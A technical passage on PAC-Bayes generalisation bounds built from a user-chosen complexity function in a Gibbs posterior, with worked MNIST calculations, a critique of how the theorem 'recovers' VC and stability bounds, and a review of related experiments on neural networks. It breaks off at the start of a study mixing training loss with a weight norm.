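The Gibbs posteriors described so far have a multiple of the training error in the exponent. Practitioners also prefer some models for other reasons, such as small weights or a short distance from initialisation, and may suspect that one of these tracks the generalisation gap. In 2020 Yoonho Lee and colleagues proposed a bound of the form "gap ≤ μ(h, S) + ε" for any function μ the user chooses. Its failure probability depends on the true risks of hypotheses trained on many separate samples, so nobody can compute it. Viallard and colleagues obtained a computable bound by putting μ in the exponent of a Gibbs distribution.

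Their parametric function μ takes a hypothesis and a sample and returns a number. It defines the posterior

ρ_S(h) = exp(−μ(h, S)) / Z,

where Z is the integral of exp(−μ(g, S)) over all hypotheses g. Hypotheses with a low μ have a high density. Unlike the formula for ρ_β, this one has no factor π(h), so recovering ρ_β requires μ(h, S) = β R_S(h) − ln π(h).

**Theorem 3 of Viallard and colleagues.** Fix a prior π with positive density, a function μ, and a measure φ(h, S) of the generalisation gap, such as m times the binary kl. Draw a sample S, a hypothesis h from ρ_S, and a second hypothesis h′ from the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ over all three draws,

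φ(h, S) ≤ μ(h′, S) − μ(h, S) + ln( π(h′)/π(h) ) + ln( (4/δ²) · E_S E_π[exp(φ)] ).

The guarantee is for h, and h′ is only for comparison. The last term is constant because it averages over all samples and all hypotheses under the prior.

### Replacing the normalising constant with one draw

The proof starts from the disintegrated PAC-Bayes bound, whose complexity term is ln(ρ_S(h)/π(h)). Writing out the Gibbs density gives

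ln( ρ_S(h)/π(h) ) = −μ(h, S) − ln π(h) − ln Z.

The user can evaluate μ and π at h, but for a neural network Z is an integral over all possible weights, which no computer can work out. However, Z is also an average under the prior:

Z = E_π[ exp(−μ(g, S)) / π(g) ].

The quantity inside this average is never negative. By Markov's inequality, a single draw h′ from the prior therefore satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

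exp(−μ(h′, S)) / π(h′) ≤ (2/δ) · Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

−ln Z ≤ μ(h′, S) + ln π(h′) + ln(2/δ).

Using the disintegrated bound with δ/2 as well, and adding up the two failure probabilities, completes the proof.

The confidence term becomes 2 ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). For δ = 0.05 it rises from 3.0 to 7.4, which with 60,000 examples adds only 0.00007 to a bound on the binary kl. The bound can loosen much more if the draw h′ underestimates Z. Markov's inequality makes h′ unlikely to overestimate Z by a large factor, but h′ can underestimate Z by any factor, and the bound is then too large by the logarithm of that factor. This happens when a few rare hypotheses account for most of Z.

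### A uniform prior

If the hypothesis class is bounded, the prior can be uniform, and the ratio π(h′)/π(h) is then 1. With φ equal to m times the binary kl, the average of exp(φ) is at most 2√m, by the same inequality of Maurer's from 2004 that underlies the Seeger–Maurer bound. This gives Corollary 4 of Viallard and colleagues: with probability at least 1 − δ,

kl( R_S(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ [ μ(h′, S) − μ(h, S) + ln(8√m/δ²) ] / m.

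The MNIST training set has m = 60,000 examples. Suppose δ = 0.05 and μ = α·R_S, with α = m. A network with random weights gets about 90% of the digits wrong, so suppose also that R_S(h′) = 0.9 and R_S(h) = 0.01. The difference in μ is then 60,000 × 0.89 = 53,400, and the constant is 13.6. Dividing their sum by m shows that the binary kl is at most 0.8902, which limits the true risk of h to about 0.61. If h′ had the same training error as h, only the constant would remain, and the limit would be about 0.012.

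When α = m, more data does not improve the bound of 0.61, because the complexity term α·0.89/m is 0.89 at every sample size. When α = √m, which is 245 here, the complexity term shrinks like 1/√m and the bound on the true risk is 0.021. This assumes that such a flat Gibbs distribution still produces a hypothesis with 1% training error.

### How steep to make μ

If μ is constant, the complexity difference is zero, but h is then a uniformly random hypothesis and nothing has been learned. A steep μ concentrates the posterior on hypotheses that fit the data, but it also makes for a large complexity difference between a typical h′ and a typical h.

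A simple case shows where the balance lies. Suppose that hypotheses with a total prior probability of e^(−100) have a training error of 0.01, and that all the others have a training error of 0.9. The Gibbs distribution gives the good ones a relative weight of e^(0.89α − 100), so it switches to them at α ≈ 112. These are the resulting limits on the true risk for m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05:

| α | Training error of h | One prior draw (Corollary 4) | Exact Z | Bound from α alone |
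|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.906 |
| 150 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| 60,000 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.017 | 0.16 |

The best α for Corollary 4 is just above the switch. In a real network, the training error falls gradually as α grows, so each increase in α improves accuracy somewhat but also loosens the bound.

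With the exact Z, a steeper μ costs nothing extra here, since the posterior is already spread over all the good hypotheses and a larger α does not narrow it. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, give a formula that explains the difference between the two columns. For μ = α·R_S and a uniform prior,

ln( ρ_S(h)/π(h) ) = the integral, for β from 0 to α, of (mean training error of the Gibbs posterior at β) − R_S(h).

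This follows because the derivative of −ln Z with respect to β is the mean training error at β. In the example, the mean error is 0.9 up to β ≈ 112 and 0.01 after that, so the area is 112 × (0.9 − 0.01) ≈ 100 for any larger α. With a single prior draw, the curve is replaced by a horizontal line at R_S(h′), and the area becomes a rectangle that keeps growing with α.

Maurer and colleagues estimate the curve by running noisy gradient methods at a series of temperatures. On MNIST and two other image datasets, their bounds came close to the test error for true labels and remained correct for random ones. Known results on how fast these methods approach the Gibbs distribution are too weak to make the computed bounds rigorous, so the computation relies on a heuristic calibration step.

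Maurer's earlier paper compares his bound, which is based on the prior volume V, with the one by Viallard and colleagues. His complexity term is αr + ln(1/V(R_S(h) + r)), and r can be chosen to minimise it. In the bound by Viallard and colleagues, r is R_S(h′) − R_S(h) for a single random draw h′ from the prior, and the volume is absorbed into the confidence parameter. In the example, the best choice is r = 0, where V is e^(−100) and the complexity is 100, but a draw from the prior will almost never be that good. Maurer's bound is therefore far tighter for a steep μ, although V is as hard to compute as Z.

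Drawing more than one h′ helps a little. The average of exp(−μ(h′, S))/π(h′) over n independent draws also has mean Z, so Markov's inequality still applies. With a uniform prior, the term μ(h′, S) becomes at most the smallest μ among the n draws plus ln n. The guarantee would not hold if we picked the best draw without adding ln n. A thousand draws add at most about 6.9, while at α = 60,000 each percentage point by which the best draw improves on a typical one reduces the term by 600.

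The last column of the table comes from a different choice of prior. A prior must not depend on the sample, but it may depend on the unknown distribution D. Guy Lever and colleagues used this in 2013 to compare the posterior exp(−α R_S(h)) with the prior exp(−α R(h)), both up to normalisation. The two differ only through the gap between R_S and R, which is itself small. Viallard and colleagues adapt the argument to a single draw and obtain

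kl( R_S(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ [ α²/(8m) + α·√(L/(2m)) + L ] / m, with L = ln(6√m/δ).

For α = m this gives 0.16 in the example, where Corollary 4 gives 0.61. Adding a penalty on the weights to μ does not change the value, because the prior can include the same penalty. For training error plus such a penalty, Corollary 4 is therefore often weaker. But the bound from α alone has the same complexity term for random labels as for real ones, and it does not cover a μ that depends on the sample in a more complicated way, such as a function that a second neural network has learned.

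### A prior learned from separate data

Corollary 4 is loose for steep μ because a uniform draw h′ fits the data so badly. Corollary 5 of Viallard and colleagues uses a better prior. Let π(h) be proportional to exp(−ω(h)), where ω may depend on a separate sample S′ but not on S. The logarithm of π(h′)/π(h) is ω(h) − ω(h′), so with probability at least 1 − δ

kl( R_S(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ [ (μ(h′, S) − ω(h′)) − (μ(h, S) − ω(h)) + ln(8√m/δ²) ] / m,

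where m counts only the examples in S.

With μ = α·R_S and ω = α·R_S′, the complexity difference is

α · [ (R_S(h′) − R_S′(h′)) + (R_S′(h) − R_S(h)) ].

Each bracket is how much worse one hypothesis does on the sample it was not fitted to. Suppose we split 60,000 examples in half and set α = 30,000, and that each hypothesis errs on 1% of its own half and 1.5% of the other. The difference is then 300, and the true risk of h is at most about 0.032, a much better bound than 0.61.

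An ordinary test set gives an even tighter bound. Here h depends only on S, so S′ is a fresh test set for it, and Langford's bound for a fixed hypothesis limits its true risk to about 0.017. That test bound no longer applies if h depends on both halves, as it can when μ = α·R_S + ω, which makes the complexity difference α·[R_S(h′) − R_S(h)]. With the same errors on S as before, the bound on the true risk of h is then 0.024. But h′ does not depend on S, so S can serve as its test set, which again gives a bound of 0.017.

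*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) finds the same pattern in published PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks. When researchers learn the prior from part of the data, the bound is usually close to what they would get by training on that part alone and testing on the rest. These bounds also tend to be tight only when the posterior stays very close to the prior. Most of the learning then happens before the PAC-Bayes argument applies, so the bound does little to explain why the learning succeeded.

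### Choosing μ amounts to choosing the posterior

Viallard and colleagues point out that the form exp(−μ) covers every positive density. For any posterior ρ_S with such a density, such as a Gaussian around the trained weights, setting μ(h, S) = −ln ρ_S(h) gives ρ_S back, with Z = 1. The theorem therefore applies only to posteriors that the disintegrated bound already covered.

Rewriting the complexity terms in densities shows what the second draw costs. Z cancels in the difference between μ(h′, S) and μ(h, S), so for every μ

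μ(h′, S) − μ(h, S) + ln( π(h′)/π(h) ) = ln( ρ_S(h)/π(h) ) + ln( π(h′)/ρ_S(h′) ).

The disintegrated bound contains only the term for h. Averaged over both draws, the right-hand side is KL(ρ_S‖π) + KL(π‖ρ_S), where the second term comes from the second draw. The second term can be much larger than the first. At α = 60,000 in the table, KL(ρ_S‖π) is 100 and KL(π‖ρ_S) is 53,300. For a Gaussian posterior with the same centre as a Gaussian prior and a tenth of its width, each weight contributes 1.8 to the first term and 47 to the second.

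The disintegrated bound is therefore the better choice when the posterior's density is known exactly. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) uses it directly for a single weighted vote drawn from a learned distribution. Theorem 3 is useful when the density is known only up to its normalising constant, Z. A user can then write a preference over models as a formula, sample from the resulting distribution with a method that does not need Z, and still compute a bound.

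Calling μ a complexity function can be misleading, because μ(h, S) enters the bound with a minus sign. Suppose the prior is uniform and μ is the size of the weights. If two networks are drawn from the same posterior and compared with the same h′, the one with larger weights has the smaller complexity term. This is because the bound increases with the posterior's density relative to the prior, and that density is lower for the network with larger weights. The absolute size of μ does not matter either, since adding any function of S alone to μ changes neither the posterior nor the bound. Viallard and colleagues avoid the problem by using "complexity measure" only for the entire right-hand side of the bound.

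The prior limits what any choice of μ can achieve. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that for most PAC-Bayes bounds on the average risk, the best value over all posteriors depends only on how training errors are distributed under the prior, so the network's structure and the data's source matter only through that distribution. Averaging the disintegrated bound over h, with λ fixed, gives a bound of this type, so no choice of μ can bring that average below the best value the prior allows.

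They also calculate how much prior probability good hypotheses need. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035, the bound with a fixed λ can guarantee an error of 1.5% only if hypotheses with less than 1.65% training error have a total prior probability above 5.3 × 10^(−12). A model that guesses every MNIST label independently at random has a chance below 10^(−50,000) of reaching that training error. Even if every hypothesis under the prior sorted the digits perfectly into 20 clusters and labelled the clusters at random, the probability would be only 1.9 × 10^(−20). Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter PAC-Bayes bounds should require less, but those bounds also need a prior that favours good hypotheses before the sample is used.

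The user must also choose μ, as a function of h and S, before looking at the sample. Trying k candidates and reporting the best bound requires replacing δ with δ/k, which adds 2 ln k to the constant, or 4.6 for ten candidates. This increase is small compared with the differences in μ above.

Theorem 3 holds even when the user cannot compute μ. Viallard and colleagues describe μ = α·R(h) as the ideal choice, because the posterior would then concentrate on the hypotheses with the lowest true risk. The theorem covers this choice, but a user who does not know D can neither sample from the posterior nor evaluate the bound.

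## Recovering both kinds of bound from one theorem, and what that proves

Theorem 3 also holds for functions μ that nobody can compute, so Viallard and colleagues can use it to derive purely theoretical results. In an appendix, they derive a uniform-convergence bound from one choice of μ and an algorithm-dependent bound from another that differs in a single term. If changing that term really turned a guarantee for one learner's output into a guarantee for the whole class, the theorem would connect the two kinds of bound, and other values of the term might give useful bounds in between.

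### The derivation

The derivation starts from a bound that someone has already proved. Let Φ(δ) be its value, where the capital letter distinguishes it from φ, the measure of the generalisation gap. In the uniform case (Corollary 21), the premise is that with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample

φ(f, S) ≤ Φ(δ) for every f in H.

Φ may depend on the class, the data distribution and m, but it has the same value for every hypothesis and every sample. The premise is easy to satisfy if Φ need not be small. With losses between 0 and 1, the gap never exceeds 1, so Φ = 1 satisfies it.

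The rest takes four steps.

1. Set μ(h, S) = −φ(h, S) − Φ(δ/2) − ln π(h).
2. Apply Theorem 3 with δ/2 in place of δ. The terms in ln π cancel. Writing K for the constant ln( (16/δ²) · E_S E_π[exp(φ)] ), we get, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,
   φ(h, S) ≤ [ −φ(h′, S) − Φ(δ/2) ] + [ φ(h, S) + Φ(δ/2) ] + K.
   The first bracket comes from μ(h′, S) and the second from −μ(h, S).
3. Use the premise. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the largest value of φ(f, S) in the class is at most Φ(δ/2), so −Φ(δ/2) is at most minus that largest value. Make this replacement in the first bracket and leave the second bracket alone.
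4. Subtract φ(h, S) from both sides and rearrange. With probability at least 1 − δ,
   sup over f in H of φ(f, S) ≤ Φ(δ/2) + K − φ(h′, S).

For the algorithm-dependent case (Corollary 23), Φ is a bound that holds only for the learner's output A(S), such as a stability bound. Steps 1 and 2 are the same. In step 3, φ(A(S), S) takes the place of the supremum, and the result is

φ(A(S), S) ≤ Φ(δ/2) + K − φ(h′, S).

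Both results contain the true risk of h′, which is unknown. Corollary 22 removes it for the Rademacher bound. Here φ is √m times the gap, and Markov's inequality and Hoeffding's lemma limit the remainder K − φ(h′, S) at the cost of a further share of δ. After division by √m, with probability at least 1 − δ every f in H satisfies

R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ Rad_m(H) + √( ln(4/δ) / 2m ) + ( ln(128/δ³) + 2 ) / √m.

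For δ = 0.05, ln(128/δ³) is 13.8, so the last term is 0.16 at m = 10,000 and 0.065 at m = 60,000. The original Rademacher bound has no such term. The term shrinks as m grows because φ includes the factor √m. If φ were the gap itself, the term would stay above 13 at every sample size.

The same steps work for the VC bound and for the stability bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff. These are the terms added to the training error for δ = 0.05, before and after the derivation:

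| Known bound | m | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension 10 | 10,000 | 0.138 | 0.299 |
| VC dimension 10 | 60,000 | 0.062 | 0.128 |
| Uniform stability, β = 1/m | 10,000 | 0.061 | 0.233 |
| Uniform stability, β = 1/m | 60,000 | 0.025 | 0.095 |

At m = 10,000, a rule with 8% training error from the class of VC dimension 10 had a guaranteed true error of at most 21.8%. The recovered bound guarantees only that the true error is at most 37.9%.

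Viallard and colleagues expect this loss because they start from the known bound, and they note that the recovered bound approaches the original as m grows. The absolute difference does shrink, but the VC bound shrinks at nearly the same rate as the remainder. Even at a million examples, the VC term and the remainder are both about 0.016.

The remainder is also larger than it needs to be. At m = 10,000, setting φ to 744 times the gap instead of √m = 100 times, and applying Hoeffding's lemma more carefully, would reduce the remainder from 0.16 to 0.037. It never reaches zero, though.

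### What is left after cancelling

Viallard and colleagues do not carry out the following check, but it needs only their definitions. In step 2, Φ(δ/2) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and φ(h, S) appears on both sides. Cancelling them before using the premise leaves

φ(h′, S) ≤ K.

This inequality no longer contains Φ or h. The hypothesis h′ comes from the prior, which does not depend on the sample, so the inequality means only that a hypothesis chosen without looking at the data probably has a small gap. Hoeffding's inequality already gives a tighter bound. At m = 10,000, with a failure probability of 0.025, it limits the gap of h′ to 0.014, while the inequality from Theorem 3 limits it to 0.089.

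The recovered uniform bound is therefore the sum of two inequalities:

- the premise, that the largest φ(f, S) is at most Φ(δ/2);
- the result of Theorem 3, that K − φ(h′, S) is at least 0.

Adding a non-negative number to the right-hand side of a valid bound gives another valid bound that is no tighter. Whenever the inequality from Theorem 3 holds, the recovered bound is at least Φ(δ/2), which is normally larger than the original bound Φ(δ). Step 3 obscures this because it replaces one copy of Φ and keeps the other, so the known bound seems to follow from the theorem.

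The Gibbs distribution shows the same thing. Its density is proportional to exp(−μ(h, S)), which here equals π(h) · exp(φ(h, S)) · exp(Φ(δ/2)). The last factor is the same for every hypothesis and disappears when we normalise. The uniform and the algorithm-dependent derivations therefore use exactly the same posterior,

ρ_S(h) = π(h) · exp(φ(h, S)) / E_π[exp(φ)].

This distribution gives high density to hypotheses with large gaps. With φ equal to √m times the gap and m = 10,000, increasing a hypothesis's gap by 0.1 multiplies its density relative to the prior by about 22,000. A learner that sampled from this distribution would favour overfitted hypotheses. The distribution is unrelated to the algorithm A in Corollary 23, which could be any stable learner and whose output enters the derivation only through the premise.

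Any constant in μ would have worked equally well. The μ printed in Corollary 22 contains ln(2/δ) where the proof needs ln(4/δ), but the mismatch does not affect the argument. We could even put a false bound into μ, such as Φ = −1, and Theorem 3 would still give φ(h′, S) ≤ K. Only step 3 requires Φ to be a true bound, and that step does not use Theorem 3.

So the premise determines whether the final bound is uniform or algorithm-dependent. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out that an algorithm-dependent bound relies on an assumption about the learner, for example that its output does not depend strongly on the sample. Neither μ nor Theorem 3 includes such an assumption. The stability of A and the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity of the class matter only in the earlier proof of Φ.

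If Φ varied with h, as in Langford's Occam's razor bound, it would no longer disappear in the normalisation, so the Gibbs distribution would change. But φ(h, S) would still cancel, and the theorem would again give only the known bound plus a non-negative remainder.

By this standard of generality, much weaker results would qualify, such as Hoeffding's inequality for one hypothesis g fixed in advance. With high probability, the inequality limits g's gap to at most some ε, so ε minus the gap is non-negative. We can add this difference to any known bound Φ and "recover" Φ plus a remainder, but that doesn't show that the inequality contains VC theory.

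### A function that nobody can compute

The μ in these derivations contains φ(h, S), which includes the true risk R(h), so it is as unusable in practice as the ideal choice μ = α·R(h). They are still valid derivations, and the final Rademacher bound contains neither h nor h′. But the derivations are not examples of a user choosing a complexity function and getting a bound from it.

Suppose we replace the gap in μ with an estimate computed from h and S. The terms then no longer cancel. With ĝ(h, S) as the estimate of φ(h, S), and μ = −ĝ − ln π, the same application of Theorem 3 gives

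φ(h, S) − ĝ(h, S) ≤ K − ĝ(h′, S).

This limits how far the estimate can fall below the actual gap for the drawn hypothesis h, but it is no longer a derivation of a VC or stability bound.

The cancellation also stops if μ contains only part of the gap. Let φ be t times the gap, and let μ contain half of it, so that μ(h, S) = −(t/2) · gap(h) − ln π(h). Applying Theorem 3 with failure probability δ and limiting its last term by Hoeffding's lemma gives

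gap(h) + gap(h′) ≤ (2/t) · [ ln(4/δ²) + t²/(8m) ].

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the best t is 768, and the right-hand side is 0.038. The posterior is now proportional to π(h) · exp(384 · gap(h)), so it still gives extra weight to hypotheses that overfit. Even so, the theorem guarantees that a hypothesis drawn from the posterior does not overfit by much. This result does not rely on any earlier bound on the class.

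A steeper posterior would concentrate on the hypotheses with the largest gaps, so a guarantee for its draws would come close to uniform convergence and would be a genuine derivation. However, if μ contains s times the gap, then t must exceed s, and the term t²/(8m) grows with t. Ignoring the term for h′, the limit on gap(h) is at least s/(2m) for any t, so the guarantee is vacuous once s reaches 2m. The same obstacle arose earlier with C(λ). For the network with 1.65 million weights, λ had to be above about 7.6 million, but with 10,000 examples the guarantee here is already vacuous at s = 20,000.

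### What the paper claims

Viallard and colleagues present the corollaries as a way to obtain existing bounds from Theorem 3, not as new bounds. They say the theorem is general enough for this, but that having to rely on a previously known bound is a drawback. They leave new uniform-convergence and algorithm-dependent bounds to future work, and call deriving a new uniform-convergence bound through a choice of μ "highly non-trivial".

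These caveats appear in the appendix. The introduction says only that the result is general enough to give bounds on well-known complexity measures such as the VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity, and the main text adds that a suitable μ gives uniform-convergence and algorithm-dependent bounds. A reader who stopped there could easily think that Theorem 3 explains why a class of small VC dimension generalises. The appendix states the assumptions accurately, but "general enough to obtain" still somewhat overstates the role of a theorem that does nothing to make the final bound small.

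The paper's main results do not depend on these corollaries. Corollaries 4 and 5 use a computable μ and no previously known bound on the class, so the cancellation does not affect them.

### Three meanings of "interpolate"

When people say a bound interpolates between uniform-convergence and algorithm-dependent bounds, they may mean that it recovers both, that it belongs to a continuous family running from one to the other, or that its value adapts to the data. A construction can have one of these properties without the others.

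The general theorem of Viallard and colleagues recovers both kinds of bound, up to the remainder. One setting gives a bound for the whole class, and another gives a bound for a single output. But recovering a known bound is informative only if the theorem doesn't assume it. If it doesn't, we learn that one argument underlies both. For finite classes, the PAC-Bayes bound gives the union bound in this way when the prior is uniform and the posterior is on one hypothesis. Viallard and colleagues assume the known bound, so recovering it shows only that their theorem is compatible with it.

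A continuous family has a parameter that moves the guarantee gradually from one end to the other, with valid bounds in between. In the example from Negrea and colleagues, the number of redrawn bits is such a parameter, and only the intermediate values give useful bounds. We can try to build a family from Corollaries 21 and 23 by putting a weighted average of the two known bounds into μ,

μ(h, S) = −φ(h, S) − [ (1 − s)·Φ_uniform + s·Φ_algorithm ] − ln π(h),

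with s running from 0 to 1. Nothing changes along the way. The Gibbs distribution is the same for every s, and so is the inequality that Theorem 3 gives. The weighted average is a valid bound for the learner's output if both known bounds hold, but it is never better than the smaller of the two. At m = 10,000, halfway between the VC bound of 0.138 and the stability bound of 0.061 is 0.10, and anyone who has both bounds would simply use 0.061. For the rest of the class there is no reason for the average to hold at all. The construction therefore does not provide a continuous family.

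*Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Amit, Moran and colleagues, 2022) also assumes a known uniform bound, but scales it according to the total variation distance between the posterior and the prior, so the result can be much smaller than the assumed bound when the two are close. The paper uses the word "interpolate" for this gradual change. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the set of hypotheses that the guarantee covers, from a single output to the whole class.

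A bound adapts to the data if its value depends on the sample and is smaller when the sample, or the hypothesis learned from it, is favourable. Rivasplata and colleagues distinguish bounds that depend on the unknown distribution, which can show how a method behaves on different distributions, from bounds computable from the data, which are useful for building and comparing predictors. According to Bastian and colleagues, PAC-Bayes bounds are generally tight and computable because they depend on the data. This dependence also allows a learner to minimise the bound directly during training, and so to output a predictor together with its guarantee.

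The recovered bounds do not adapt in this sense. Φ is the same for every sample by definition, and so is the whole right-hand side of Corollary 22. The remainder in Corollaries 21 and 23 varies with the sample only through the gap of h′, a hypothesis chosen independently of that sample. Theorem 3 with a computable μ does adapt, because the formula in Corollary 4 can give different values for real and random labels.

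## Tests on neural networks with chosen and learned complexity functions

Corollaries 4 and 5 allow functions μ that a user can compute, and Viallard and colleagues tested several of them on image classifiers. Their results are easier to judge alongside the values of other PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks. Earlier experiments tested how well common complexity measures track the generalisation gap.

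### PAC-Bayes values for trained networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained a network with SGD on a two-class version of MNIST and placed a Gaussian around the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight. They then minimised the PAC-Bayes bound by gradient descent over the centre and the variances. The prior was a Gaussian around a point fixed in advance, and a union bound over a grid of widths let them choose its width afterwards.

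The bounds on the average error of networks drawn from this Gaussian were between 16% and 22%, depending on the architecture, while the average error on held-out data was about 3%. VC bounds on MNIST are already vacuous for a network with 72 units in its first layer.

Later researchers obtained much tighter values by learning the prior from part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues list bounds that María Pérez-Ortiz and others published in 2021, next to an ordinary test-set bound for the network at the centre of the prior. These are some of the values for CIFAR-10, at a confidence level of 96.5%:

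| Layers | Data used for the prior | PAC-Bayes bound | Test-set bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 0.290 | 0.258 | 0.252 |
| 9 | 70% | 0.238 | 0.225 | 0.217 |
| 15 | 50% | 0.195 | 0.174 | 0.169 |
| 15 | 70% | 0.167 | 0.156 | 0.149 |

The test-set bound is tighter in every row, although it needs no PAC-Bayes theory. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) presents its values as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but the values in the table are four years older. The paper also gives a way to optimise bounds for the 0–1 loss, which has no useful gradient.

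Compression can also tighten these bounds, because a network that needs fewer bits to describe can have a smaller KL divergence from a suitable prior. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this in 2022 to get some of the tightest bounds for image classifiers. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the KL divergence and the training error in these bounds separately. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the KL divergence hardly changed with the number of training examples. Most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and grew with the number of examples. The guarantee is still valid for the compressed network, but it does not explain why the original network, which often has almost no training error, generalises.

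The same limitation affects language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that the non-vacuous bound for Meta's LLaMA2 holds for versions with two bits per weight and may not hold for the original model.

Bounds on prompts do not depend on the complexity of the weights. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of e^230 possibilities, so with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the union bound adds 0.34 to the training error. With 100 examples it adds more than 1, so *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses a prior that favours some prompts over others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models trained on rewards that a program can check. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that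 grade other models' answers, and finds that a variant of Catoni's bound is the tightest in its setting.

### How well complexity measures follow the gap

A measure can be useless as a numerical bound and still rank networks correctly by their generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main analysis used CIFAR-10 and varied seven settings, such as depth, learning rate and batch size, with three values each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They trained every network to about the same training loss, because otherwise that loss alone could have predicted the gap.

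The first score is Kendall's τ, which is based on whether the measure and the gap put each pair of networks in the same order. It is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for complete disagreement. A measure can do well on τ by tracking a single setting. One that ordered networks by depth alone, and at random when depths were equal, would score 0.362. The second score, Ψ, therefore compares networks that differ in one setting at a time and averages over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on Ψ.

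| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from spectral norms of the layers | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| The true gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

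The path norm adds up the squared products of weights along all paths from input to output. Sharpness measures how small a change in the weights can push the training error up to 10%. Several norms in published bounds tend to be larger for networks with smaller generalisation gaps. Increasing dropout, which switches off random units during training, usually reduces the gap, but it was associated with larger values of most norms. The noisy copy of the true gap has a Ψ of only 0.487, so many of the compared networks must have had nearly equal gaps.

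Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*) object to the averaging because it hides the changes a theory fails to predict. They argue that a theory that explains generalisation should predict the effect of every change it claims to cover. They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each pair of configurations that differed in one setting, they trained networks with ten random seeds per configuration and counted how often each measure predicted the wrong direction of change. Every measure was wrong every time on at least one pair.

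This test is strict because a single bad pair decides the score. Most measures still correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and on SVHN alone some were fairly reliable for 90% of the pairs. Changes of width were hard to predict partly because they had little effect on the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 pairs had a change that stood out from noise.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a valid bound can contain a quantity that has no effect on the error. A support vector machine finds the shortest weight vector that separates the training data with a given margin, and a bound on its error grows with the vector's length. Multiplying the learned vector by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the bound, if applied to the new vector, ten times larger. The length reflects how hard the data were to separate only if this learner produced the vector.

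Zhang and Louis found an extreme case of this with the path norm, which had done best among the norms in the table. They trained a ResNet-50 network on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, using either SGD with momentum or Adam, another common optimiser. At the same learning rate, the path norm on the smallest training sets was about 10⁵ with SGD and about 10⁻¹ with Adam. Reducing the learning rate tenfold raised Adam's value to at least 10⁵. These changes hardly affected the test error. The PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to such choices, but its values were nearly identical for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, though CIFAR-10 is much harder.

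### Sampling by noisy gradient descent

Viallard and colleagues put a measure into μ, draw a network from the resulting Gibbs distribution, and check how close the bound in Corollary 4 or 5 comes to the test error. This requires more of a measure than a good ranking. They use MNIST and FashionMNIST and average all results over five runs. The network has four convolutional layers with ten channels each. These dimensions imply 7,790 weights and biases, far fewer than the 60,000 training examples, so the experiments do not directly test networks with more weights than training examples.

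To draw from the Gibbs distribution they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Write μ = α·ν, where α sets how steep μ is. Each step changes the weights h by

h ← h − η · (gradient of ν at h) + √(2η/α) · ε,

where η is the learning rate and ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian noise. The gradient moves h towards low values of ν, while the noise keeps it from settling at the minimum. A larger α means less noise. With a very small η and enough steps, the distribution of h approaches the Gibbs distribution.

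In practice, the experiments ran for ten epochs, or passes over the data, in batches of 64 (about 9,400 steps), and halved η after each epoch. Since the 0–1 loss has no useful gradient, ν contains the cross-entropy loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

### Steepness and weight norms

The first study sets μ to α times the training loss and varies α from √m to m. Increasing α lowered the test error but loosened every bound except Corollary 5, which uses half the data to learn the prior. This matches the earlier calculations, in which an h′ from a uniform prior fits the data badly and one from a learned prior fits it well. At small α, Corollary 5 did worse than the other bounds because only half the examples were left for learning the posterior.

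One of the competing bounds, which learns its prior from the same sample as the posterior, was also loose. The prior is proportional to exp(−α′·loss), and replacing one training example changes its density by a factor of at most exp(2α′/m). Replacing all m examples can therefore change the logarithm of the density by up to 2α′, which the bound adds to its complexity term. At α′ = m, this adds 2 to the limit on the binary kl, so even for a network with no training errors the bound on the true error is about 86%. If α′ is small, the prior is too spread out for h′ to have a low training loss.

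The second study mixes the training loss with a norm:

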